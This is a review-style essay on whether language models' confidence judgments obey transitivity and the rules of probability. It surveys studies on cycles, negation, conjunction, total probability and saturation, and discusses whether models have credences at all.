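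Other researchers have tested whether models' comparisons of things other than confidence are transitive. Liu, Guo and colleagues (*Aligning with Logic*, 2024) asked models to compare summaries, documents and events. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, 2025) had models choose between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (*Can LLMs Rank?*, 2026) asked which of two households should get housing first, and which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. Wasson, Song and colleagues (*Do large language models rank moral values?*, 2026) asked models which of two moral violations was worse.

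| Study | What the models compared | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Coherence of summaries, relevance of documents, order of events | 10, from 2024 or earlier | 68% to 97% of five-item sets had no cycle |
| Song and colleagues | Gambles | 10 versions of Llama 2 and 3 | 11 clear violations in 600 tests |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Priority for housing or emergency care | 3, with 7 or 8 billion parameters | The model with the most stable rankings usually had the most cycles |
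| Wasson and colleagues | Moral violations | 5, including GPT-5.2 | 36 of 60 sets satisfied weak stochastic transitivity |
| Chawla and colleagues | Jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations, half-lives of isotopes | 7 open-weight models | Noise around one ranking did not explain the inconsistencies |

Most of these figures are far better than chance. Random choices would leave 12% of sets without a cycle for five items, and 0.24% for the seven moral principles in Wasson and colleagues' study. The models therefore had at least a partial order in most tasks. Comparing city populations or half-lives is probably the closest of these tasks to comparing confidence in factual answers, but a model that compares two cities is judging their size, not its own chance of being right.

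Pokharel and colleagues show why a stable ranking is not evidence that the comparisons are consistent. They counted cyclic triples with a formula that needs only the number of comparisons each item wins. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so summing this over all items gives the number of triples without a cycle. If four items have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, the sum is 3 + 1 = 4, so none of the four triples is cyclic. If they have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so two of the four are cyclic.

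They also measured how closely the final rankings from separate runs agreed. Qwen2.5-7B had the most stable rankings on all four datasets but the least consistent comparisons on three of them, while Llama 3 8B had the most consistent comparisons on all four. A model can repeat the same cyclic answers on every run, and the aggregation method will then produce much the same ranking each time.

### Noise and near-ties

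The simplest explanation for a cycle is that the model has one ranking and sometimes departs from it by chance. This is most likely when items are nearly tied, and a prompt that forbids ties makes it more likely. A model that is equally confident in three answers may then have to choose between them at random, and could produce a cycle without being incoherent.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether such noise is enough. If each item has a fixed score and the noise is the same for every item, a larger gap between two scores makes the higher-scoring item more likely to be chosen. When A ranks above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the largest of the three, so P(A over C) must be at least as high as both P(A over B) and P(B over C). This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity.

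They asked about every pair among 50 items in each task, with four wordings and both presentation orders, and measured how far the probabilities fell short of this condition. The shortfall was larger than noise around one ranking would produce, even within a single wording and presentation order. The typical excess over that noise was 0.0002 on the probability scale for Qwen 3.6 35B's comparisons of cities, but 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B's moral choices.

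A violation of strong stochastic transitivity need not involve a cycle. If P(A over B) is 0.9, P(B over C) is 0.6 and P(A over C) is 0.7, the condition fails, but the majority answers still give the ranking A, B, C. The result therefore rules out a ranking with the same noise for every item, but not one in which some pairs are harder to compare than their scores suggest, for example because the items have little in common.

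Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of the two possible answers directly from the models, so random variation between runs cannot explain why 24 of their 60 sets failed weak stochastic transitivity. Near-ties might still explain these failures, because a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.51 can be enough to create a cycle. The models were often close to indifferent. Only 8 of the 60 sets followed one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, and GPT-5.2 produced 6 of those 8.

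When Liu and colleagues had models reason step by step before each choice, the share of sets containing a cycle rose in 29 of 30 combinations of model and task and stayed the same in the other. They suggest that the model may apply a different standard in each comparison. They tested older models, and Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in their tests, so the effect on current reasoning models remains uncertain.

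### The order in which the options appear

Many models favour an option because of its position in the prompt. When Liu and colleagues had Mistral 7B compare summaries, its choices were transitive in 95% of five-item sets, but it made the same choice only 60% of the time after they swapped the two options. High transitivity can therefore coexist with a strong effect of position. In the extreme case, if the researcher always presented the items in the same list order, a model that always picked the option shown first would produce a perfectly transitive ranking that merely copied the list.

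In Wasson and colleagues' study, each model judged six groups of moral violations in two orders. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or which comparisons were cyclic, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and group. In one group, Grok ranked physical harm as most serious in the original order and second least serious in the reversed order.

Researchers often combine both orders to cancel this bias, but doing so can hide the absence of a ranking. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders before testing for transitivity. A model that always chose the first gamble would then appear to pick each gamble half the time. Probabilities of one half for every pair satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and fit a mixture of orderings, so this model would pass both tests without comparing the gambles. The small number of violations in that study is therefore weak evidence that the Llama models had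 consistent preferences. Ten of the 11 violations were of the mixture condition, and all 11 came from models further trained as chatbots or to follow instructions.

Pooling can also create a ranking that appears in none of the individual sets. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

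### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues also fitted a model that allows up to five orderings, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores and its own share of the answers. It usually predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains for half-lives and moral dilemmas. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two of the inferred orderings placed Denver third among the 50 cities, and the ordering with the largest share placed it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. If a model's confidence varied in this way, its confidence in an answer could be high on some runs and low on others, and a single score would not show the difference.

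Wasson and colleagues found much less support for mixtures, which fitted only 13 of their 60 sets. Two differences between the tests could explain this. Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit, whereas Chawla and colleagues allowed random errors within each ordering and tested only whether several orderings predicted the answers better than one. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their orderings to answers pooled over wordings and presentation orders, so some of the orderings may reflect differences between prompts. Wasson and colleagues point out that the average of several sets of answers can fit a mixture even when the separate sets do not, but if all the separate sets fit, the average must fit too.

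Mixtures of orderings do not explain all the inconsistencies in Chawla and colleagues' data either. For Gemma 3 12B, the fit found a single ordering each for jokes, cities and half-lives, yet the model violated strong stochastic transitivity on all three tasks by more than noise would predict. Some of its inconsistency must have another source, such as noise that differs from pair to pair.

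## Which logical rules models' confidence statements break

Confidence statements can break the rules of probability without containing a cycle. Suppose a chatbot gives 0.6 to the claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and 0.5 to the claim that it did not. The numbers are incoherent because they add up to 1.1 instead of 1. Their order is fine, since 0.55 and 0.45 would rank the two claims the same way and add up to 1.

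Now suppose the chatbot is surer that the tower opened in 1889 than that it is 330 metres tall, and also surer that it did not open in 1889 than that it is not 330 metres tall. No probability function fits both comparisons. If A is more probable than B, then 1 − P(A) is smaller than 1 − P(B), so not-A must be less probable than not-B. Lowering both numbers slightly repairs the first pair of answers, but repairing these comparisons requires changing the order.

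| Rule | Answers that break it | Does their order reveal the violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 0.85 for "1889", 0.80 for "before 1900" | Yes |
| Conjunction | 0.4 for "rain and wind", 0.3 for "wind" | Yes |
| Negation, one claim | 0.6 for A, 0.5 for not-A | No |
| Negation, two claims | 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.5 for not-A, 0.4 for not-B | Yes |
| Partition | 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for three options, exactly one of which is true | No |
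| Total probability | 0.5 for rain overall, but 0.3 if the wind turns and 0.4 if it doesn't | Yes, because 0.5 is outside the range from 0.3 to 0.4 |

The answer in the last column can change if the agent ranks more claims. Adding a reference event, such as "a fair coin will land heads", can make a numerical violation visible in the order. With heads at 0.5, a claim at 0.6 and its negation at 0.55 both rank above it, which no probability function allows.

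### More specific and more general claims

Monotonicity is the easiest ordinal rule to test, because it needs only two claims, one of which entails the other. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) had GPT-4o write 517 claims whose truth is uncertain, including one about whether left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o also wrote a more specific version, a more general version and a negation of each claim, and the researchers checked them by hand. Seven models, from Gemma 7B to GPT-4o, then gave a percentage for each statement.

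On average, the models stated lower confidence in the more specific claim than in the original in 58% of cases, and higher confidence in the more general claim in 72%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 66% and 74%. They rose to 76% and 83% when the researchers replaced the numbers it wrote with an average of the five most likely number tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

These figures overstate the violations because they count ties as failures. Monotonicity allows two claims to receive equal confidence, although Freedman and Toni argue that every change they made to a claim alters its probability at least slightly. A model that answers in multiples of five cannot express a one-point difference. Gemma 7B gave the more specific claim lower confidence in only 45% of cases, which would be worse than guessing if it never gave ties. Both tests check the same rule, so the rule cannot explain the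 gap between 58% and 72%.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, the decision model whose choice in the activist-group problem changed with the description. Jev returns a probability instead of text. For Qwen, they mainly used the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. For example, the passages from a medical study might support the answer "affirmative", "negative" or "inconclusive" to its research question. "The label is inconclusive" entails "the label is not affirmative", so the first statement cannot deserve more confidence than the second. They counted only violations of this rule larger than 0.05, which occurred in 8.4% of checks for Jev and 14.5% for Qwen.

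### Conjunctions

A conjunction entails each of its parts, so giving "A and B" higher confidence than B violates monotonicity. In *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, made this error on between 0% and 10% of 50 items.

The same five models did much worse on a test that Cho and Koshiyama call dose-response. The prompts supplied increasing amounts of evidence for or against an outcome, so the probability should have moved steadily in one direction, but it reversed in 27% to 47% of cases. Such a reversal may be poor judgment, but it doesn't break any axiom. It would be odd but coherent to think that someone who studies for four hours is less likely to pass an exam than someone who studies for two. The conjunction figure is therefore the better measure of incoherence.

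Asking about the statements together seems to reduce conjunction errors a little. For *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) wrote character sketches in the style of Tversky and Kahneman. One described a keen birdwatcher named Tomasz, and models rated how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. They rated this conjunction and its parts either in separate conversations or in a single answer. Jhang subtracted the rating of the less likely part from the rating of the conjunction, so a positive difference is a violation.

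This difference was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when statements were rated in separate conversations rather than together for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rating the statements together makes the constraint between them visible, but it also gives the ratings a shared context, and Jhang notes that the test cannot separate these explanations. The test also compares averages, which can hide individual violations. For Sonnet 5.5 and the higher Gemini setting, conjunctions were rated below their less likely part on average, even in separate conversations.

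Jhang also cites the study of GPT-5 by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, giving a violation rate of 18.8% for the model's ratings and 58.5% for people's.

### Claims and their negations

The negation rule requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 100%. When the models Freedman and Toni tested stated percentages directly, the total differed from 100% by more than 15 points for 64% of claims on average, and for 46% with GPT-4o. These violations are numerical, so they can't be detected just from knowing which of the two a model considers more likely.

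Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure in 60 scenarios, such as a student taking an exam. Their measure, called skew, amounts to

skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

with both probabilities in percent. Fourteen models had positive average skews, from 4.2 to 16.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones, of −5.1 and −7.7. When the prompt stated the relevant rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, the average departure was zero.

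A positive skew shows that a model gives too much probability to success and failure together. The formula does not support Cho and Koshiyama's interpretation of a positive skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism, because exchanging the two probabilities leaves the skew unchanged. A model that answers 70% for success and 40% for failure has a skew of 10, and so does one that answers 40% for success and 70% for failure. A model with a positive skew could be overrating success, failure, or whichever outcome the question mentions.

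The results are still good evidence of numerical incoherence, and training affects its direction. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with versions further trained for chat, and found that the skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. For example, it fell from 16.1 to −0.1 in Qwen3 14B and rose from −6.4 to 18.7 in Llama 3.2 3B.

The skews varied between scenarios, with standard deviations of 6 to 12 points, so they could change the order of the answers, which a constant skew would not do. Suppose a model gives one project a 62% chance of success and a 48% chance of failure, and another project 60% and 41%. It ranks the first project higher for both, though the project more likely to succeed should be less likely to fail. Models probably did this for some pairs of scenarios, but Cho and Koshiyama did not count them.

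Li and colleagues compared models' confidence in "the label is X" and "the label is not X" for 480 pairs. The two confidences should add up to 1. On average, the total was off by 0.064 for Jev's answers and by 0.293 for Qwen's token probabilities. Jev's answers vary somewhat when identical requests are repeated, but that much variation would put a coherent model's total off by only about 0.013 on average, so noise alone does not explain Jev's violations.

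The size and direction of the violations also depended on the estimator. Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, so a program that accepts any statement above 0.5 would reject both. For the label "entailment", which applies when one sentence makes another definitely true, the average probability was 0.11 for the statement and 0.42 for its negation. When Qwen wrote its probabilities as numbers, the average miss fell to 0.122, and it favoured "yes" for both more often than "no" for both. The same program would then accept both sides of 47 pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence partly reflects how the probabilities are obtained.

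### Adding up the alternatives

Partition rules concern options of which exactly one must be true. An early test of such addition rules dates from 2024, when Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. A typical pair was rain and cold on a randomly selected day in England. They combined the answers into expressions that equal 0 for any probability function, including

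P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

The deviations followed a pattern that psychologists had found in people. Expressions with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms averaged close to 0. Those with one extra added term came out too high, and those with two extra came out higher still. Larger models deviated less, though none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a theory of human judgment, the Bayesian Sampler, may explain this. It assumes that a person imagines N instances of a situation, counts how often the event occurs, and combines the count with a prior expectation centred on one half. If p is the underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior, the average judgment is

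N/(N + 2β) × p + β/(N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, the formula becomes 0.8p + 0.1. It changes coherent probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for "B but not A" and 0.8 for "A or B" to 0.50, 0.34 and 0.74. The first two now add up to 0.84, so the expression above is 0.10 instead of 0. The three claims keep their order because the formula increases with p. An agent whose average judgments followed it exactly would therefore break addition rules without breaking any ordering rule.

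The evidence for this explanation is weak. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory based on noise fits the models' answers equally well. A model that always answered 0.5 would also produce this pattern.

The formula 0.72p + 0.14 nevertheless comes close to Jev's averages. Li and colleagues found that Jev's separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of 160 items. The formula predicts averages of 0.38 for single labels and 0.62 for statements that name two labels, and the actual averages were 0.380 and 0.624. But statements of the form "the label is not X" averaged 0.674, higher than predicted, although they mean the same as naming the other two labels. The formula also fails for some individual answers, because it never goes below 0.14 and Jev sometimes gave probabilities as low as 0.01. Any pull towards one half must therefore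 be weaker when Jev is confident. Jev's negation errors were indeed larger on uncertain items.

Qwen's token probabilities for the three labels erred in the other direction, adding up to only 0.71 on average. The table gives the average size of each error.

| Check | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| "X" and "not X" should add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| The three labels should add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
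| "Y or Z" should equal "Y" plus "Z" | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "Not X" should equal "Y or Z" | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| A yes-or-no question should agree with a multiple-choice question | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Differences in wording may cause some of these errors. Li and colleagues did not test paraphrases, but models assigned different probabilities to the same event when it was described as "not X" and as "Y or Z".

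### Total probability

The law of total probability connects a direct answer with the answers to its component questions. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested it on seven current models. One item asks whether a textile plant will close, and supplies reports from several news sources, with records of how often some of them were right before. Each source is either careful or careless. In separate conversations, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one source, the *Gazette*, is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers satisfy

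P(close) = P(careful) × P(close | careful) + P(careless) × P(close | careless)
= 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Suppose a model gives all the components correctly but answers 0.35 when asked directly. This breaks the law numerically but not the order, because 0.35 still lies between 0.114 and 0.374. A direct answer of 0.40 would break the order as well, because the plant cannot be more likely to close overall than it is in both possible cases.

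Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The gap between 0.35 and 0.307 is about 0.2 on this scale. Near a probability of one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A gap can come from inconsistent judgments or from answers that vary with the wording, so Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Gaps of +0.3, 0 and −0.3 would suggest unstable answers, while three gaps of +0.3 would suggest a lasting inconsistency. If σ is the typical variation between wordings, the persistent gap satisfies

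(persistent gap)² = average over items of (mean gap across wordings)² − σ²/3

The last term removes the variation that would remain after averaging three wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
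| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent gap was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, though the estimates are rough because they rest on 83 cases. The persistent gap gives extra weight to large errors. DeepSeek's can exceed its average gap because DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and far off on a few.

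Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but much more of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Averaging over several wordings would therefore help GLM more. No single correction would remove the persistent gaps, because they mostly differed from item to item. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, a model's answers were neither more nor less coherent on the wordings that led it to reason for longer.

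The models did well on simpler rules. For every model, the probabilities of the possible cases added up to 1 with a median error of at most 0.02. The errors were much larger in the other studies, but Potash's models could reason before answering and had the evidence in their prompts, while Li and colleagues had turned Qwen's reasoning off. When Potash's prompts gave all the numbers for a simple calculation, the gaps almost disappeared. The gaps were largest when models had to judge a claim with several linked parts from verbal descriptions, such as a source being "almost always correct", averaging 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini.

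Potash also had the correct probabilities, and found that items with larger gaps between the direct and calculated answers had larger errors in every model, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two different answers to the same question cannot both be right. But a gap doesn't show which answer is wrong, and the calculated answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer on only 39% to 49% of items.

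### How saturation hides violations

A model can pass several of these tests by being nearly certain of everything. If it states a confidence of 1.0 for both a hard question and an easier one that the hard question entails, it satisfies monotonicity. The product rule says that the probability of two steps together equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Stating 1.0 throughout satisfies this rule too, because 1 = 1 × 1. This crowding of reported confidence near the top of the scale is called saturation.

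Matta and colleagues measured the confidence of Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking in three ways: its stated confidence, the token probabilities of "True" and "False", and agreement among 16 sampled answers. Nearly all values from the first two measures were at the extremes of the scale, while values from sample agreement covered the whole scale.

| Check | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Agreement among samples |
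|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 1 of the total for competing answers | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Departure from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |

The first row shows why stated confidence's fairly good result on the product rule is misleading. If 16 samples contain six different answers to one question and the model is nearly certain of each, its stated confidences add up to close to 6 instead of 1. Agreement among samples scores 0 only because shares of the same 16 answers always add up to 1.

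Monotonicity showed a similar contrast, with a violation rate of 4.9% for saturated confidence and 31.0% for agreement among samples. Matta and colleagues interpret the low rate as a ceiling effect and the high one as a failure of the model that saturation had hidden. The first half of this interpretation is convincing, because agreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones much better (AUROC 0.825, against 0.559 and 0.596 for the other two estimators), so the order of the saturated values held little information.

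A model that gave 1.0 to every claim would have no violations by Matta and colleagues' method but would fail every comparison by Freedman and Toni's, because the two methods score ties differently. A useful report of monotonicity would give separate figures for correct orders, ties and reversals.

Saturation can also raise coherence scores on negation. In Li and colleagues' test, 70% of the probabilities Qwen3.8-27B wrote were either 0.95 or 0.05, and a pair with one of each adds up to exactly 1. Li and colleagues therefore also compared Jev and Qwen on pairs where both gave the original statement similar probabilities. The difference in coherence between Jev and Qwen's token probabilities remained just as large. Potash addressed this problem by choosing items whose correct probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9.

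### What the 31% figure measures

Matta and colleagues derived their 31% from two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where this engineer was born?" They compared a model's confidence in its answer to the whole question with its confidence in its answer to the second step when the prompt supplied the correct answer to the first. The second step alone should be easier, so they counted higher confidence on the whole question as a violation of monotonicity.

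This conclusion requires that whenever the model's answer to the whole question is right, its answer to the second step is right too. Matta and colleagues state that this holds by construction of the dataset. But it need not hold if the model is wrong about the first step. Suppose the engineer was born in Kazakhstan, and a model has these credences:

| Question | Model's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
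| Where was the engineer born? | France | 0.90, with 0.10 for Kazakhstan |
| What is the capital of the country where the engineer was born? | Paris | 0.90 |
| What is the capital of Kazakhstan? | Astana | 0.60 |

The model is 90% confident that the engineer was born in France and certain that Paris is the capital of France, so it is 90% confident in its answer to the whole question. When the prompt supplies Kazakhstan as the birthplace, the model is only 60% confident that the capital is Astana. The method counts this drop as a violation, but the credences are coherent, even though the model is badly wrong about the engineer's birthplace. A single probability function can give 0.90 to France, 0.06 to Kazakhstan with Astana as its capital, and 0.04 to Kazakhstan with another capital. Monotonicity does not apply because "The engineer was born in a country whose capital is Paris" does not entail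 "Astana is the capital of Kazakhstan".

There is a limit to how much of a difference a coherent model can have. Let p be its confidence in the correct first step, and q its confidence in the second step given the correct first step. Its answer to the whole question can be right with the correct first step, which has a probability of at most pq, or with a wrong first step, which has a probability of at most 1 − p. Therefore

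confidence in the whole question − q ≤ pq + (1 − p) − q = (1 − p)(1 − q)

In the example, the limit is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the difference of 0.30 is within it. If the model were 99% sure of Kazakhstan, the limit would be 0.004, and the same difference would be a real violation. Matta and colleagues already estimated confidence in the correct first step to test the product rule, so they could recount the violations with this limit.

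The product rule results have the same problem. The test compares confidence in the whole question with p × q. In the example, these are 0.90 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, a difference of 0.84, even though the model is coherent. When Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step, its average departure from the rule fell from 0.244 to 0.144. That could mean its confidence became more coherent, or that it found the correct first step more often.

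An appendix to the study instead describes the comparison as one between the whole question and its first step. The entailment can fail there too. A model asked which continent the engineer was born on could correctly answer "Asia" because it wrongly believed he was born in Mongolia.

Sampling noise could add apparent violations. With 16 samples per question, a model whose long-run agreement was 80% on both questions would show higher agreement on the whole question in about 41% of cases. Matta and colleagues argue against noise as the explanation because a different inconsistency grew when they increased the samples from 4 to 16. But that test concerned paraphrases, so it does not show that the monotonicity violations would persist with more samples. They do describe many of the decreases in confidence as substantial, which makes noise a less likely explanation for those cases.

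The 31% therefore measures how often the order was unexpected, and it is unknown how much of that is incoherence. Most of it could come from mistakes about the first step, or from a difference between how often the model gives an answer and its credence in that answer. The rates for other models don't make the size of the problem any clearer. They ranged from 14.3% for Llama 3.2 3B to 40.0% for Llama 3 8B, but the standard errors imply that these rates are based on only about 14 and 35 questions, respectively.

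The paraphrase results are better evidence of incoherence, because two wordings of the same question should receive the same confidence whatever the model believes. The average difference between wordings was 0.163 when confidence was measured by agreement among samples, compared with 0.025 for the saturated values.

### A test of additivity on rankings

These studies do not test qualitative additivity or Scott's condition as rules about order. Li and colleagues check whether the probability of "Y or Z" equals the sum of its parts, which is a numerical rule. Their data could also be used, without further queries, to check whether Jev gives "X or Z" a higher probability than "Y or Z" when it gives X a higher probability than Y.

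A direct test could use the three world's fair years, with a prompt stating that the tower opened in 1889, 1900 or 1878. The three states give eight propositions and therefore 28 pairs. In 19 of these pairs, one proposition entails the other, so they test monotonicity. The other nine compare two single years, two pairs of years, or one year with the other two together. Additivity links six of them:

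| If the model ranks | It must also rank |
|---|---|
| 1889 above 1900 | "1889 or 1878" above "1900 or 1878" |
| 1889 above 1878 | "1889 or 1900" above "1878 or 1900" |
| 1900 above 1878 | "1900 or 1889" above "1878 or 1889" |

A model that chose at random would satisfy all three links one time in eight. Even if it got all 19 entailments right, random choices on the other nine pairs would produce a representable ordering only 12 times in 512, or about 2%. A researcher could therefore learn a lot from a few dozen such questions.

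The prompt should allow the model to answer "equally confident", since a forced choice would hide the ties that possibility theory predicts. The researcher should also ask for each comparison in a separate conversation and reverse the order of the options. The questions should be ones on which the model's sampled answers vary, because a model that is certain of one year may rate the other two equally.

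Testing Scott's condition separately requires at least five states. Five states give 496 pairs of propositions, but the four comparisons in the five-state counterexample are enough to reveal that kind of violation. A researcher could take many questions with five possible answers, put the four comparisons to a model under each assignment of answers to states, and count how often the model accepts all four.

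## What inconsistent statements show about a model's beliefs

Suppose a chatbot gives 60% to the claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and 55% to the claim that it did not. One might conclude that the chatbot has no degree of confidence in either claim and merely produces numbers. This inference has four premises:

1. No probability function could produce the model's statements.
2. The model's credences, if it has any, stayed the same from one statement to the next.
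3. The statements report those credences faithfully.
4. Anything that has credences has coherent ones.

The first three imply that any credences the model has are incoherent. With the fourth, it follows that the model has none.

A tester can calculate whether a probability function fits the statements, provided the tester has the logical relations between the claims right. The two-step questions described earlier show how a tester can get them wrong. Credences are easier to keep constant in a model than in a person, who may have second thoughts between questions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a researcher can reset a model's memory so that each conversation begins in the same state. But the prompts still differ, and a difference in wording may affect what the model computes. The other two premises are harder to defend.

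### Incoherent credences or unfaithful measurement

If a model fails a coherence test, either its credences are incoherent or the estimator does not measure them faithfully, or both, and the test alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Temperature, a setting that controls how strongly random sampling favours more likely tokens, can produce a violation by itself. At temperature T, each token's probability is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. Suppose a researcher asks a model separately about each of the three world's fair years, and "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. The table gives the long-run share of "yes" answers.

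| Claim | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1889 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It opened in 1900 | 0.155 | 0.300 | 0.396 |
| It opened in 1878 | 0.059 | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| Total | 0.714 | 1.000 | 1.229 |

For example, the figure for 1900 at T = 0.5 is 0.30² / (0.30² + 0.70²) = 0.155. The model and the order of the three years are the same in all three columns, but the answers are coherent in only one.

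*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) therefore suggests sampling at the training temperature, typically 1, and from the full range of tokens. It adds that even then, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match the model's credence in it.

Using several estimators can help to show whether violations come from the measurement or from incoherent credences. In Li and colleagues' test, Qwen's violations changed with the estimator, so measurement probably caused some of them. If very different estimators produced the same violation on the same claims, incoherent credences would be a more likely explanation.

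Passing a coherence test is not conclusive either, because many things other than belief are coherent, as Herrmann and Levinstein note. A probe that tracked which sentences are true in some other possible world would satisfy all the probability axioms without measuring what the model believes about this one.

### Whether models have credences to measure

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean it literally. These researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, such as who directed a film, and not just about which token comes next, which suggests that "confidence" isn't shorthand for token probabilities. Many of them also want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and recognise that a model could give well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person, so they probably don't use the word for just any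 number that helps predict errors.

Read literally, the attributions are true only if models have credences, which Keeling and Street understand as mental states that help to cause behaviour. They think it is plausible but unproven that models have them. For example, a model can find its way around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe the place. Credences might explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes can also predict better than chance from a model's internal states whether a sentence is true, but those states could be belief-like without coming in degrees, or even be desires whose strength happens to correlate with truth.

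Keeling and Street's doubts about measurement would remain even if models had credences. A stated percentage comes from random sampling, so the model might have written a different one on another run. This is a good reason not to treat a single report as the model's credence, but a noisy measurement can still be informative. Keeling and Street accept that the distribution of many reports might indicate a credence if researchers could explain the connection.

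### Confidence as the probability of assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's credence by how probable it is that the model will assent to a claim. They consider the prompt "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "sure", and all the ways of dissenting. Then

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

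If a model assents to the 1889 date with probability 0.60, dissents with probability 0.15, and avoids the question with probability 0.25, its credence in that date is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80.

The definition does not require the credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat adding up to 1 as a norm for rational believers, and say that a model that violates it is less rational but still has credences. Under this definition, the premise that anything with credences has coherent ones is false.

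Keeling and Street reject a formula of the same form, partly because it ignores hedged replies. Suppose a model replies "yes" with probability 0.18, "no" with probability 0.02 and "unlikely" with probability 0.80. The formula gives a credence of 0.90, although the model would usually call the claim unlikely. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word such as "probably" with the degree of confidence the word expresses. Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedges deliberately, so that researchers can check whether a model's hedges match its credences. This aim is sensible, but the example shows that the resulting credence can be badly misleading.

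The other reason is that equivalent prompts produce different probabilities. A model may answer 0.70 when asked "Is it true that p?" and 0.80 when asked "Is it the case that p?", and choosing either prompt as the standard seems arbitrary. Hofweber and colleagues could call such a model irrational, but they would still have to explain why one prompt measures its credence and the other doesn't.

Another limit, which they acknowledge themselves, is that the definition covers only beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that could lie.

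### Which models ought to be coherent

Even if a model has credences, they may not have to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues call something irrational if it fails to meet the norms of rationality, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if those norms do not apply to it, as with a toaster.

They argue that a model trained only to predict text is generally arational. Its internal states work as they should if they help predict the text, much of which is contradictory. A false representation that improved the predictions would not be a defect, whereas a false belief is defective simply for being false. A model trained only on text therefore lacks beliefs in this sense, even if it represents the world in detail.

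Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can then count as beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues say the same of models that receive information through a camera and models trained on text that people selected for its truth. Joyce's accuracy argument applies to these models as it does to people, because incoherent credences are needlessly far from the truth.

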